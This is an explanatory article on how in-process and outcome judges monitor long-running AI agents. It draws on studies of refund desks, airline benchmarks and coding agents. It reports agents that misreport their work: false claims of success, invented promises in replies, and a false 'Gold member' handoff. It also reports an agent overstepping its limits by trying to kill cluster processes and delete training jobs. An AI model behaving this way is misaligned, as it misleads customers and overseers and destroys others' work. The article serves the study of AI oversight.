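# How in-process judges differ from outcome judges for long-running AI agents

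## What in-process and outcome judges are

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or querying a database, and reading the result before choosing the next one. A judge is a model or program that assesses the agent's work. In-process judges assess intermediate steps while the agent is working. Outcome judges assess what the agent delivers, which may be its reply, the finished work, or the resulting state of a database or set of files. Developers use both to train agents, evaluate them before release, and supervise them in live use.

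### A refund, step by step

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk for an agent that handles refunds. The agent has tools for fetching a customer record, looking up an order, reading a policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund, escalating a case and replying. A written procedure requires it to identify the customer first, then find the order and consult the policy that covers the item. It may issue a refund only after an eligibility check, and only for the authorised amount. If the order does not qualify, it must escalate the case. Its reply may state only what the tool results support.

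Suppose a customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent fetches the customer's record and confirms that the order belongs to that person. This is one step, which consists of the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result. The agent then looks up the order, reads the returns policy, runs the eligibility check, refunds $80 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The full record, from the request to the final reply, is a run. Other writers call it a trajectory, a trace or a transcript.

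Mohammadi's payment tool issues a refund even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, as a real payments interface would. An agent can skip the check and still pay the right amount and send the right reply. This is a silent fault, a wrong step that doesn't change the required end state.

A judge receives part of an agent's run, called its view, and returns a verdict. One view might hold every step, while another holds only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Nothing outside the view can affect the verdict, so the view limits what the judge can catch.

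### View, timing and effect

The labels "process" and "outcome" combine three separate questions: what the judge reads, when it rules, and what its verdict does. In *CXBench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction, but one omits a notice that the bank owes the customer. A check of the final records accepts both runs, so the benchmark also grades the process, meaning the conversation and the tool calls. It uses fixed rules for things like the order of events and a language model for wording. This grading happens after the run, when the customer has already gone without the notice.

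*CXBench* also contains a control with different timing, which acts before a dispute is submitted and can prevent the submission. In the default mode, the agent can only draft the dispute, and the surrounding software submits the draft once the customer has confirmed its details. This control reads only a handful of fields.

So a judge that reads the agent's steps is not necessarily an in-process judge. Judging the steps after the run has ended is run review, which is common. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on reviewing agents during execution, lists after-the-fact operation as a limitation of existing evaluators that examine intermediate steps. An in-process judge ruling on the refund can see the earlier steps and the proposed payment, but must decide without knowing how the case will end. A run reviewer can also see how the case ended, but rules as late as an outcome judge.

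The effect of a verdict also varies independently. A verdict can block an action, trigger a correction to the agent, serve as a reward in training, select the best of several attempts, or only be logged. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents the same kind of model-based judge in two roles. In one, the judge scores outputs offline in batches. In the other, it reviews the transcript at runtime as soon as the agent has produced its output, and the agent revises until the work passes or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

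Four common arrangements differ on all three questions.

| Arrangement | What it reads | When it rules | What the verdict does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The proposed action, often with the steps so far | Before the action runs | Allows or blocks the action |
| Run review | The whole run | After the run | Records scores or labels, which can also feed training |
| Test suite at the end | The finished work | After the run | Records a pass or fail, which can also serve as a reward |
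| Grader that returns work | The finished draft | After each draft | Accepts the draft or sends it back with corrections |

A gate is an in-process judge that must approve an action before it runs. OpenAI's documentation page *Guardrails and human review* shows one around a tool that cancels orders. When the agent calls the tool, the software pauses the run and records a request for approval instead of executing the call. A person or a policy approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from its saved state. On the support desk, a gate could hold the $80 until the eligibility check appeared in the record. The page also describes a check on the final output, which is an outcome judge because it reviews the finished reply, and which can stop that reply from leaving the system.

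OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes reviewing an agent's run by scoring or labelling the complete log of its decisions, tool calls and reasoning. Developers use the results to find where their agents go wrong. The review happens after the run, so it cannot prevent an action recorded in the log, such as a refund.

The standard example of an outcome judge in coding is a test suite. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The tests don't check how the agent arrived at its solution.

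The grader that returns work for revision is the hardest of the four to label. It is an outcome judge because it evaluates finished work, but its verdict also changes what the user receives. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a grader compares each draft with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and works in a separate context so that the agent's choices do not influence it. If the draft falls short, the grader returns "needs_revision" with an explanation, and the agent tries again. The limit is three rounds by default and twenty at most. Revision works better for a report or a spreadsheet than for a payment, because revising a draft does not bring back money the agent sent while producing it.

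### Kinds of outcome judge

Authors define "outcome" differently. Anthropic defines it as the final state of the environment. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Mohammadi's "outcome judge" reads the request and the reply, but not the end state. Two papers on outcome judging can therefore describe judges that share only their timing.

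A judge that reads the reply can assess its tone and whether it answered the question, but must rely on the agent's claim about the $80 refund. An end-state check looks in the payment records for a refund of $80 on the right order, so it will catch a wrong amount however confident the reply. Tests go further by running what the agent made and observing how it behaves, which makes them suited to software.

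The remaining kind of judge inspects the work with tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a judge of the form ŷ = J(x, C), whose verdict ŷ depends only on the work x and the supplied context C, such as a rubric or a reference answer. An inspecting judge chooses a check, reads the result, updates its assessment and may choose another check before it gives a verdict. The survey's definition requires at least one check that gathers evidence, verifies a particular point, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check's findings. Asking several copies of a model for an overall score and counting the votes does not qualify.

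In a worked example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and a grader opens every cited web page and searches it for the quoted words. The grader sends back the first draft because it gives no figure for one category of cost and cites a news article for a company's losses when the rubric requires an official filing. It sends back the second because the new citation leads to a press release that the company had attached to a filing. A judge that saw only the brief could have noticed the missing figure but could not have checked the quotations against their sources.

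*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) treats what the judge reads and what kind of judge reads it as separate design choices. A fixed check or a model can read either the run or the end state. A fixed check compares the evidence with what its author specified in advance. A model applies a rubric, so it can recognise cases the author did not list. Developers often combine the two. In a sample refund task, Anthropic uses a model to grade empathy and clarity, one check to confirm that the refund went through, and another to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100.

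### Kinds of in-process judge

In-process judges show a similar range. The simplest apply fixed rules, such as "no refund before an eligibility check". *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes a more elaborate rule-based system called LivePlan, which assigns each of the agent's actions to a workflow phase and detects skipped phases and loops. Its rules depend on which actions an agent can take, so developers must adjust the mapping from actions to phases by hand for each new agent.

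A trained scorer instead learns from examples to give each step a number. Process reward models, which developers use to train or steer agents, are trained scorers. Step scores can also help developers choose among runs after they finish. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents with human labels on their steps, used step scores this way to help pick the best of several attempts.

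The third kind is a general language model prompted with the procedure and told to judge whether the latest steps comply with it. It needs no training data, but each inspection takes time. Wink, another system that *Cadence* describes, calls such a model at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working, and adds guidance only when the model detects misbehaviour. A correction may therefore arrive several steps after the mistake. That could be too late for a refund, where a check tied to the payment call would work better. OpenAI supports such checks before and after a tool call, and those that run before it can reject the call with a message or halt the run.

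### False alarms, misses and rare faults

Every judge makes two kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable steps or runs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of faulty ones it lets through. How far to trust an alarm depends on both rates and on how common faults are.

Suppose the support desk handles 10,000 refund requests, and 100 of the runs contain a fault. The judge has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so it catches 90 of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15 percent. On a test set with 5,000 faulty runs and 5,000 acceptable ones, the same judge would raise 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be real.

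In general, if p is the share of runs that are faulty, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When p is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Eliminating every miss in the example would raise that share only from 15 to 17 percent. For real alarms to outnumber false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to below about 0.9 percent.

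False-alarm rates that low are hard to confirm. A judge that flags none of 100 acceptable runs could still have a rate as high as 3.6 percent, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. Mohammadi calculates that if a judge had that rate and 5 percent of traffic contained faults, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. If a flag blocks the agent's action, each of the 495 false alarms delays a customer with a valid claim. If flags only select runs for review, each false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to read. The alarms still narrow the search, since a flagged run in the example is fifteen times as likely to be faulty as a run picked at random. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) likewise concludes that monitors for agents that fail without raising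 an error should rank runs for review and should not replace the review.

### Why long runs sharpen the choice

The refund takes about six steps. An in-process judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable steps would interrupt about 6 percent of faultless runs of that length. Over 200 steps, it would interrupt 87 percent of them if its errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge that misreads one step is likely to misread similar ones. Even so, a per-step error rate that is harmless on a short task can make a long one unworkable, whereas an outcome judge rules only once per run, regardless of length.

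Waiting until the end to judge a long run is also risky, because the agent has more room to do damage and its later steps build on earlier mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A classifier that checks each tool call before it runs flagged the commands. An outcome judge would have reviewed the session only after it ended and any damage was done.

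Long runs are also harder for any judge that reads the steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, needed extensive exploration to design a judge for runs with hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. This suggests that a judge that works on short records may not work unchanged on long ones, though it doesn't measure how quickly errors grow with length. An in-process judge can reduce its reading by looking at only the last few steps, but it may then reject a valid refund at step 180 because it didn't see the eligibility check at step 12.

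## Faults that the final result does not show

Whether a judge can catch a skipped eligibility check when the refund and reply are both correct depends first on what the judge can see. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot catch it, because both would be the same if the agent had run the check.

### The visibility argument

Suppose the agent refunds $80 for the broken kettle without checking eligibility. Now imagine a second run, the clean counterpart of the first, in which the agent does run the check and everything else is the same. Mohammadi shows why a judge that reads only the reply cannot tell the two apart:

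1. The judge's verdict depends only on the customer's request and the agent's reply.
2. The fault changes neither of them.
3. The judge therefore receives the same input for both runs, so it must flag both at the same rate.

A more capable judge would do no better, because it would still receive identical text for the faulty run and its clean counterpart. A judge that tends to flag refunds in general would often flag the faulty run, but it would flag the clean one just as often.

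Two real runs rarely end in identical replies, so the argument seldom applies exactly. Even so, a judge that sees only the final reply can tell faulty runs from sound ones only to the extent that their replies differ.

In an example from *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), an agent in a simulated company had to find out whether a colleague had created a page in the company wiki on a certain day. It answered no and named a different page by someone else. Two language models that saw only the question and the answer scored it 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity for that date. But the page existed, and according to the log, the agent had never opened it.

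### When a judge can look beyond the reply

The first premise fails when an outcome judge can inspect the end state or use tools, because its verdict then depends on more than the request and the reply. In Flynt's example, a judge with access to the wiki could have looked for the page. Some outcome judges do check the end state. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, includes a prompt with instructions to check the environment's current state and confirm that the expected changes exist. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) probes the machine's state after a computer-using agent finishes.

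Mohammadi calls a fault loud if the run ends without the refund or escalation that the case requires. An end-state check catches every loud fault, even when the reply gives no hint of it, but it misses silent faults. The request, the reply and the refund are the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility, so a judge that sees only those three cannot tell the two runs apart. A tool-using judge might still find the skipped check if the desk keeps a log of eligibility checks, but it would then be reading part of the record of steps.

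Flynt describes similar cases in which the agent's answer is correct but its evidence is not allowed. In one, the agent has to say whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes because of a report dated 12 March. Even if that answer is right, a judge could tell that the agent relied on the later report only by checking the record of what it opened.

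Judges that read the steps can also miss faults, because the end state can contain things that the run does not show. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compared two evaluators with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A program that read the exact state of each application agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while a language model that read the agent's reasoning, actions and visible screens agreed on 95. Some of the mistakes the model had to catch were tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

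### A controlled test of the argument

Mohammadi tested reply-only and step-reading judges on the simulated support desk. A script that always follows the procedure produced the clean runs, which cover six kinds of case, including full-price refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and orders that belong to another customer. To create each faulty run, a program made one edit to a clean run and replayed it against a fresh copy of the desk, so every tool result came from the desk itself. The edit determined the type and place of the fault, so nobody had to label the runs by hand. The test set contains 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six faults.

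Five judges assessed every run. The first was a program with eight fixed rules. The second, the reply-only judge, was the language model Qwen2.5 14B, which saw only the request and the reply. The third, the step-checking judge, was the same model, but it saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step against the procedure. The fourth was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same instructions as the third. The fifth took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge.

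All five judged finished runs, so the study tested run review, not live checks. An in-process judge would have had the same evidence of a skipped eligibility check when the agent tried to issue the refund, but it could not have seen a false promise in the reply until the agent wrote it at the very end.

Studies of judges usually report recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, which is one minus its miss rate. Mohammadi's main measure also takes into account what the judge does with the clean counterparts:

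paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean counterparts flagged

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean counterpart, and 0 if it flags faulty and clean runs equally often, however high its recall. The main experiment included clean counterparts for 251 of the 300 faulty runs, and the paired figures below use those 251 pairs.

| Fault | Required end state | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall (paired discrimination) | Step-checking judge: recall (paired discrimination) |
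|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Reached | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Reached | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the full price without the eligibility check | Reached unless a restocking fee applies | Unchanged | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the check authorised | Not reached | Unchanged | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
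| Stops before refunding or escalating | Not reached | Changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Reached | Changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall ranged from 34 to 76 percent. It flagged the clean counterparts exactly as often, so its fairly high recall on unauthorised refunds is not evidence that it detects them. Overall, it flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs.

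The judge's recall varies by fault because the faults occur in different kinds of case. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Skipped checks and excessive refunds occur only in cases where the customer is due some money, and the judge tended to flag those cases even when the run was clean. The other two faults occur in every kind of case, so the judge's recall on them is lower.

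Flag rates can mislead even when loud and silent faults are counted separately. The reply-only judge flagged 84 percent of loud faults and 45 percent of silent ones, which makes it look able to detect wrong outcomes. Compared with the clean counterparts, its discrimination was +0.39 on loud faults and +0.05 on silent ones, and all of that discrimination came from the two faults that alter the reply.

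Mohammadi later reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt but newer model-serving software. Its recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, while its discrimination stayed at zero. The software update therefore lowered the apparent detection rate by as much as 54 points, even though the judge could not detect the faults in either run.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, named the exact step where each occurred, and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. This is strong evidence that the steps contained the relevant information and that a modest model could use it. But the runs were short, with at most one fault each, and the judge had the full written procedure.

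The rule checker also raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise because none of its eight rules covers them. Mohammadi then tried a ninth rule that requires the agent to follow the scripted order of steps. It caught all 50 repeated lookups, again with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model drove the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once. The next section discusses whether such departures count as faults.

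### View and instruction

The reply-only and step-checking judges differed both in what they could see and in their instructions. The reply-only judge was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. Mohammadi tested all four combinations of view and instructions to separate their effects, included every clean counterpart, and published predictions before running the tests. Paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged was as follows.

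| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Telling a judge to check steps that it cannot see did not help. The −0.01 comes from a single pair of runs on which the judge gave different verdicts for the same input because of a quirk in the serving software.

Showing the judge every step helped a great deal even when its instructions concerned only the reply. The judge then caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or exceeded the authorised amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The instructions therefore mattered only for the two faults that did not involve moving money.

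By definition, a judge that sees only the final result cannot detect these faults. The effect of instructing the judge, however, was found in only one model. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so a stronger judge might need less instruction.

### Flagging everything, and voting

The 8B judge shows how badly recall can mislead. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99 percent but its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. Yet the judge named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its output contained information about the fault that its decision to flag did not reflect. With only one small model and one prompt, Mohammadi could not tell whether the model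 or the prompt caused this.

Majority voting over three samples did not help either. It took three times as long as a single sample, and recall on silent faults went from 76.6 to 76.0 percent, a difference well within chance. Voting corrects errors that vary from sample to sample, but this judge mostly repeated the same errors. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three samples had flagged the run.

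### What the step-checking judge missed

The judge missed most of the invented promises even though it had the evidence needed to catch them. In these runs, the agent follows the procedure correctly and then adds a false sentence to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," when no subscription appears in the run. The judge could see every tool result, and its instructions allowed a reply to assert only what those results support. It flagged 9 of the 50 runs, and its discrimination was +0.18, compared with +0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply.

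Even that small success depended on the wording. Of Mohammadi's four invented sentences, the judge flagged the one offering a €10 voucher as an apology all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined. After the false claim about the subscription, the judge went through the six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it.

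A judge told to check steps may therefore barely check the final reply. Telling it to judge the reply instead, while showing it all the steps, raised discrimination on this fault only to +0.26, and the increase could be due to chance. The obvious remedy to try is a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the record, which Mohammadi did not test.

The step-checking judge also did worse on faults that arose naturally. Mohammadi ran the agent on 60 cases with Qwen2.5 14B as its model and used the rule checker and the end state to find faults. In all 13 faulty runs, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these runs, although it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same version of the experiment. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13.

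The difference probably comes from how the runs ended. After an injected stop, the reply was always "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which makes clear that the request is unresolved. In the 7 natural cases that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved.

The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. If the checker's labels are right, the reply-only judge's flag rate was 46 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on passed runs, and the step-checking judge's was 38 points higher. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to establish which judge is better. The comparison is also limited because the same model drove the agent and judged it, and because the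 checker cannot detect repeated lookups or invented promises. The step-checking judge had a clear advantage on injected faults, but it did not show one on this small set of natural faults.

The experiment measures what each judge can catch. It gives little evidence of how often hidden faults occur, partly because the injected faults differ from those in the agent's own runs. The test set contains equal numbers of each fault by design, and two thirds of the faults leave the reply unchanged. None of the faults the checker found in the agent's own runs did so. Some injected runs also keep a reply that states the authorised amount after the agent has refunded more, whereas the real agent reported the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

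### Success by improper means

Larger studies of real agents show that runs with correct end states often include violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written company policy. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents, with four attempts at each task. For most tasks, success on the benchmark depends on the final state of the database.

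Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 review each full transcript alongside the policy and the expected solution. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of six tests:

- The agent's actions comply with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- Its claims about its own actions match what it did.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
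- It respects the customer's wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

By this standard, between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of customer. When a run also had to pass all six tests, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79 to 58 percent, Mistral's from 68 to 16 percent, and Kimi's from 61 to 27 percent. This moved Mistral, which had ranked above Kimi on the end-state check alone, below it.

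In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but later transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the database had not changed and the agent said in its final message only that it was transferring her. But the colleague would have received a false statement that could lead to compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

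Most corrupt successes are less hidden than that. In the airline runs, false statements about policy or data made up 35 percent of GPT-5's violations, 55 percent of Mistral's and 65 percent of Kimi's. In one of Kimi's runs, the agent told a customer a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool result gave 11 p.m. The database check couldn't detect this, but a judge that read the conversation and had access to the flight data could have. The 27 to 78 percent therefore measures how much an end-state check misses, and only some of those faults are visible solely in the steps.

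A manual review of all 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs confirmed between 94 and 95 percent of them for each model. This supports the judge's flags but doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The benchmark itself caused some of the confirmed violations. In a few cases the simulated customer approved a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking it had promised.

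The rate also depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) automatically extracted rules from the agents' instructions on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one rule. But across all of that model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it does not necessarily harm anyone.

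Coding agents can also succeed improperly. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They compared each run with a map of other successful solutions to the same task and scored how orderly the work was. They classed 10.7 percent as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, repeated failed attempts or not verified its work. The share ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

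In 41 of the 122 lucky passes, the agent made an incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch. Better tests could expose these defects in the finished work. In another 15 lucky passes, the agent took a valid but unusual route, so the low score is closer to a false alarm than to the discovery of a fault.

### False claims of success

The opposite failure occurs when the end state is wrong but the agent reports success. Advani (2026) called this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measured it in 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. The benchmark's check had marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. Advani sorted these failed runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion or admit failure. In a manual check of 200 runs, the sorting was the same 91.5 percent of the time.

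The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs, or 36 percent of failures and about 6 percent of all runs. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had. False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. That check may be why agents made fewer false claims in telecom, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of this kind.

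A second benchmark, AppWorld, tests agents on tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Advani found false success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 76 percent. These runs come only from agent designs that sometimes report failure, and they exclude runs in which the agent gave no final status.

An end-state check catches all of these cases because the benchmarks use it to define failure. Language models that read the run do much worse. Advani gave five models 295 τ²-bench runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Having the judge go through the run turn by turn did not help much, and neither did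 giving it the full task specification.

This does not necessarily contradict Mohammadi's results, in which a weaker model caught every hidden fault, because the tasks were different. Mohammadi's judge compared short runs with an explicit procedure, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a longer, messier run had achieved its goal. Mohammadi's invented promises are closer to false success, because in both cases the agent claims something that did not happen, and the step-checking judge also did poorly on them. Advani traces the problem to confident language. The judges rated failed runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success.

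Advani's alternative, a simple classifier trained on the words in earlier runs, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each method could flag 10 percent of runs for human review, the classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best language model found 13 percent. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 or below when it was switched between airline and retail tasks without retraining. It detects wording typical of false success in a particular setting, without checking whether the refund exists.

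False claims appear to be less common in everyday coding work than these benchmark figures might suggest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites another analysis, of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes. Because that figure is a share of the episodes found, the share of sessions could be much lower.

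Software tasks often have no complete record of the correct end state to check against, and tests cover only part of what the agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task that required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table already had a certain kind of key, the code exited before the step that ensured the indexes existed.

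## What makes an intermediate step right or wrong

In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge could compare each step with a written procedure. Many tasks have none, and no procedure covers every choice an agent makes. In those cases, a judge needs another standard for calling a step wrong, and the choice of standard can change the verdict.

### Three standards

Under a procedural standard, a step is right if it follows the task's rules, such as "no refund before an eligibility check". To check this, the judge needs only the rules and the record of what the agent did.

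Under a reasonableness standard, a step is right if it was a sensible choice given what the agent knew at the time, regardless of the outcome.

By a standard of contribution, a step is right if it makes success more likely. Let S(r) be the probability that the run will succeed, given the record r so far and assuming that the agent carries on as it usually does. If r₀ is the record just before a step and r₁ is the record just after it, including the result, then

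contribution of the step = S(r₁) − S(r₀)

In a test environment, a developer can estimate S by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. In live use, a judge has to guess S from the record.

Over a whole run, the steps' contributions add up to the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the chance of success at the start, so a mistake that lowers the chance by 30 percentage points and a repair that restores it cancel out. A step's contribution also depends on what counts as success. If a correct refund is enough, skipping the eligibility check lowers the chance of success only to the extent that it risks a wrong payment. If success also requires compliance, the run can no longer succeed once the agent has paid without checking.

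### Four cases where the standards disagree

The support desk offers an example of each. Success here means only that the customer gets the right refund.

| What the agent does | Did it follow the procedure? | Was it sensible at the time? | Did it make success more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the order by email address and finds nothing | Yes | Yes | No, the chance falls |
| Mistypes the order number, notices the wrong item, then looks up the right order | Yes | First lookup no, second yes | The chance falls, then recovers |
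| Takes the returns policy from the order confirmation instead of the policy page | No, if the rule names the page | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds the right amount without checking eligibility | No | No, if it knew the rule | Depends on when the judge asks |

In the first example, the failed search, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the order is under the customer's email address, a 30 percent chance that it is under their phone number, and a 10 percent chance that the agent can't find it. The agent plans to try both and will succeed if it finds the order, so S starts at 90 percent. The email search finds nothing in 40 of every 100 cases, and the phone number works in 30 of those 40, so S drops to 75 percent after the failed search. The search scores −15 points even though it was a sensible step, and it would have scored +10 if it had found the order.

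Contribution therefore mixes the quality of a choice with the luck of its result. To assess the choice alone, a judge can average over the results that were possible beforehand, which here gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. The average is zero because the starting estimate already assumed the agent would search. Giving up instead would have scored −90.

*AgentProcessBench* gives such cases a neutral label. Its annotators gave +1 to a correct step that advances the task, −1 to an incorrect or harmful one, and 0 to a reasonable step with little or no effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Repeating a failed action unchanged usually gets −1. The scheme draws on all three standards, because a breach of policy also gets −1. But it doesn't enforce some rules of form. For example, an agent may write to the customer and call a tool in the same message without penalty, although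 this accounted for most of the violations that Sharma and colleagues counted.

The benchmark has a propagation rule for mistakes. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error, which earns +1, or moves on to something unrelated. A contribution score would instead put most of the loss on the first wrong step and give the steps that follow from it scores near zero. When developers used the labels to choose the best of eight runs, removing the rule lowered the success rate of the chosen runs from 64 to 51 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 judging with extended reasoning, but raised it from 49 to 53 percent when the same model judged without extended reasoning.

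A step the agent never takes is harder to label because it isn't in the record. In *AgentProcessBench*, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks. Averaging step labels can therefore favour an agent that gives up.

To catch an omission, a judge has to attach it to a step that the agent did take, such as a refund issued without the check that should have come first. The judges tested in *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had instructions to flag a missed tool call or a missed question to the user. But if the agent had said it would do something, the judges were to assume it would do so in the next step, unless the current step ended the run. A live judge needs some such allowance, because the agent may still make a check that it hasn't made yet.

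### What hindsight changes

Suppose 90 percent of customers who ask for a refund are eligible, and the agent refunds a customer without checking. At that moment the refund has a 90 percent chance of being right, and a check would have brought that close to 100. If the customer turns out to be eligible, a run reviewer who scores the step by its result will find no harm in it, but a live judge would have been right to count it as a risk.

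Hindsight can also help a judge avoid errors. In *AgentProcessBench*, the value of a neutral step often became clear only later, for example when it emerged whether the agent used a document it had retrieved. A live judge has to rate the retrieval before knowing whether the agent will use the document.

Later evidence helps a judge decide what a step achieved, but can mislead it about whether the step was sensible. *AgentProcessBench* gives its judges the whole run and tells them to consider only what the agent knew at each point. This safeguard is weaker than removing the later steps, because the judges still read them.

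Pisupati and colleagues showed their judges each step with only the record up to that point, and without the judges' own earlier verdicts. The runs came from τ-bench's retail tasks and from DA-Code, a set of data-science coding tasks. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the judges' flags with access to the full run. In a first batch of 15 runs that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

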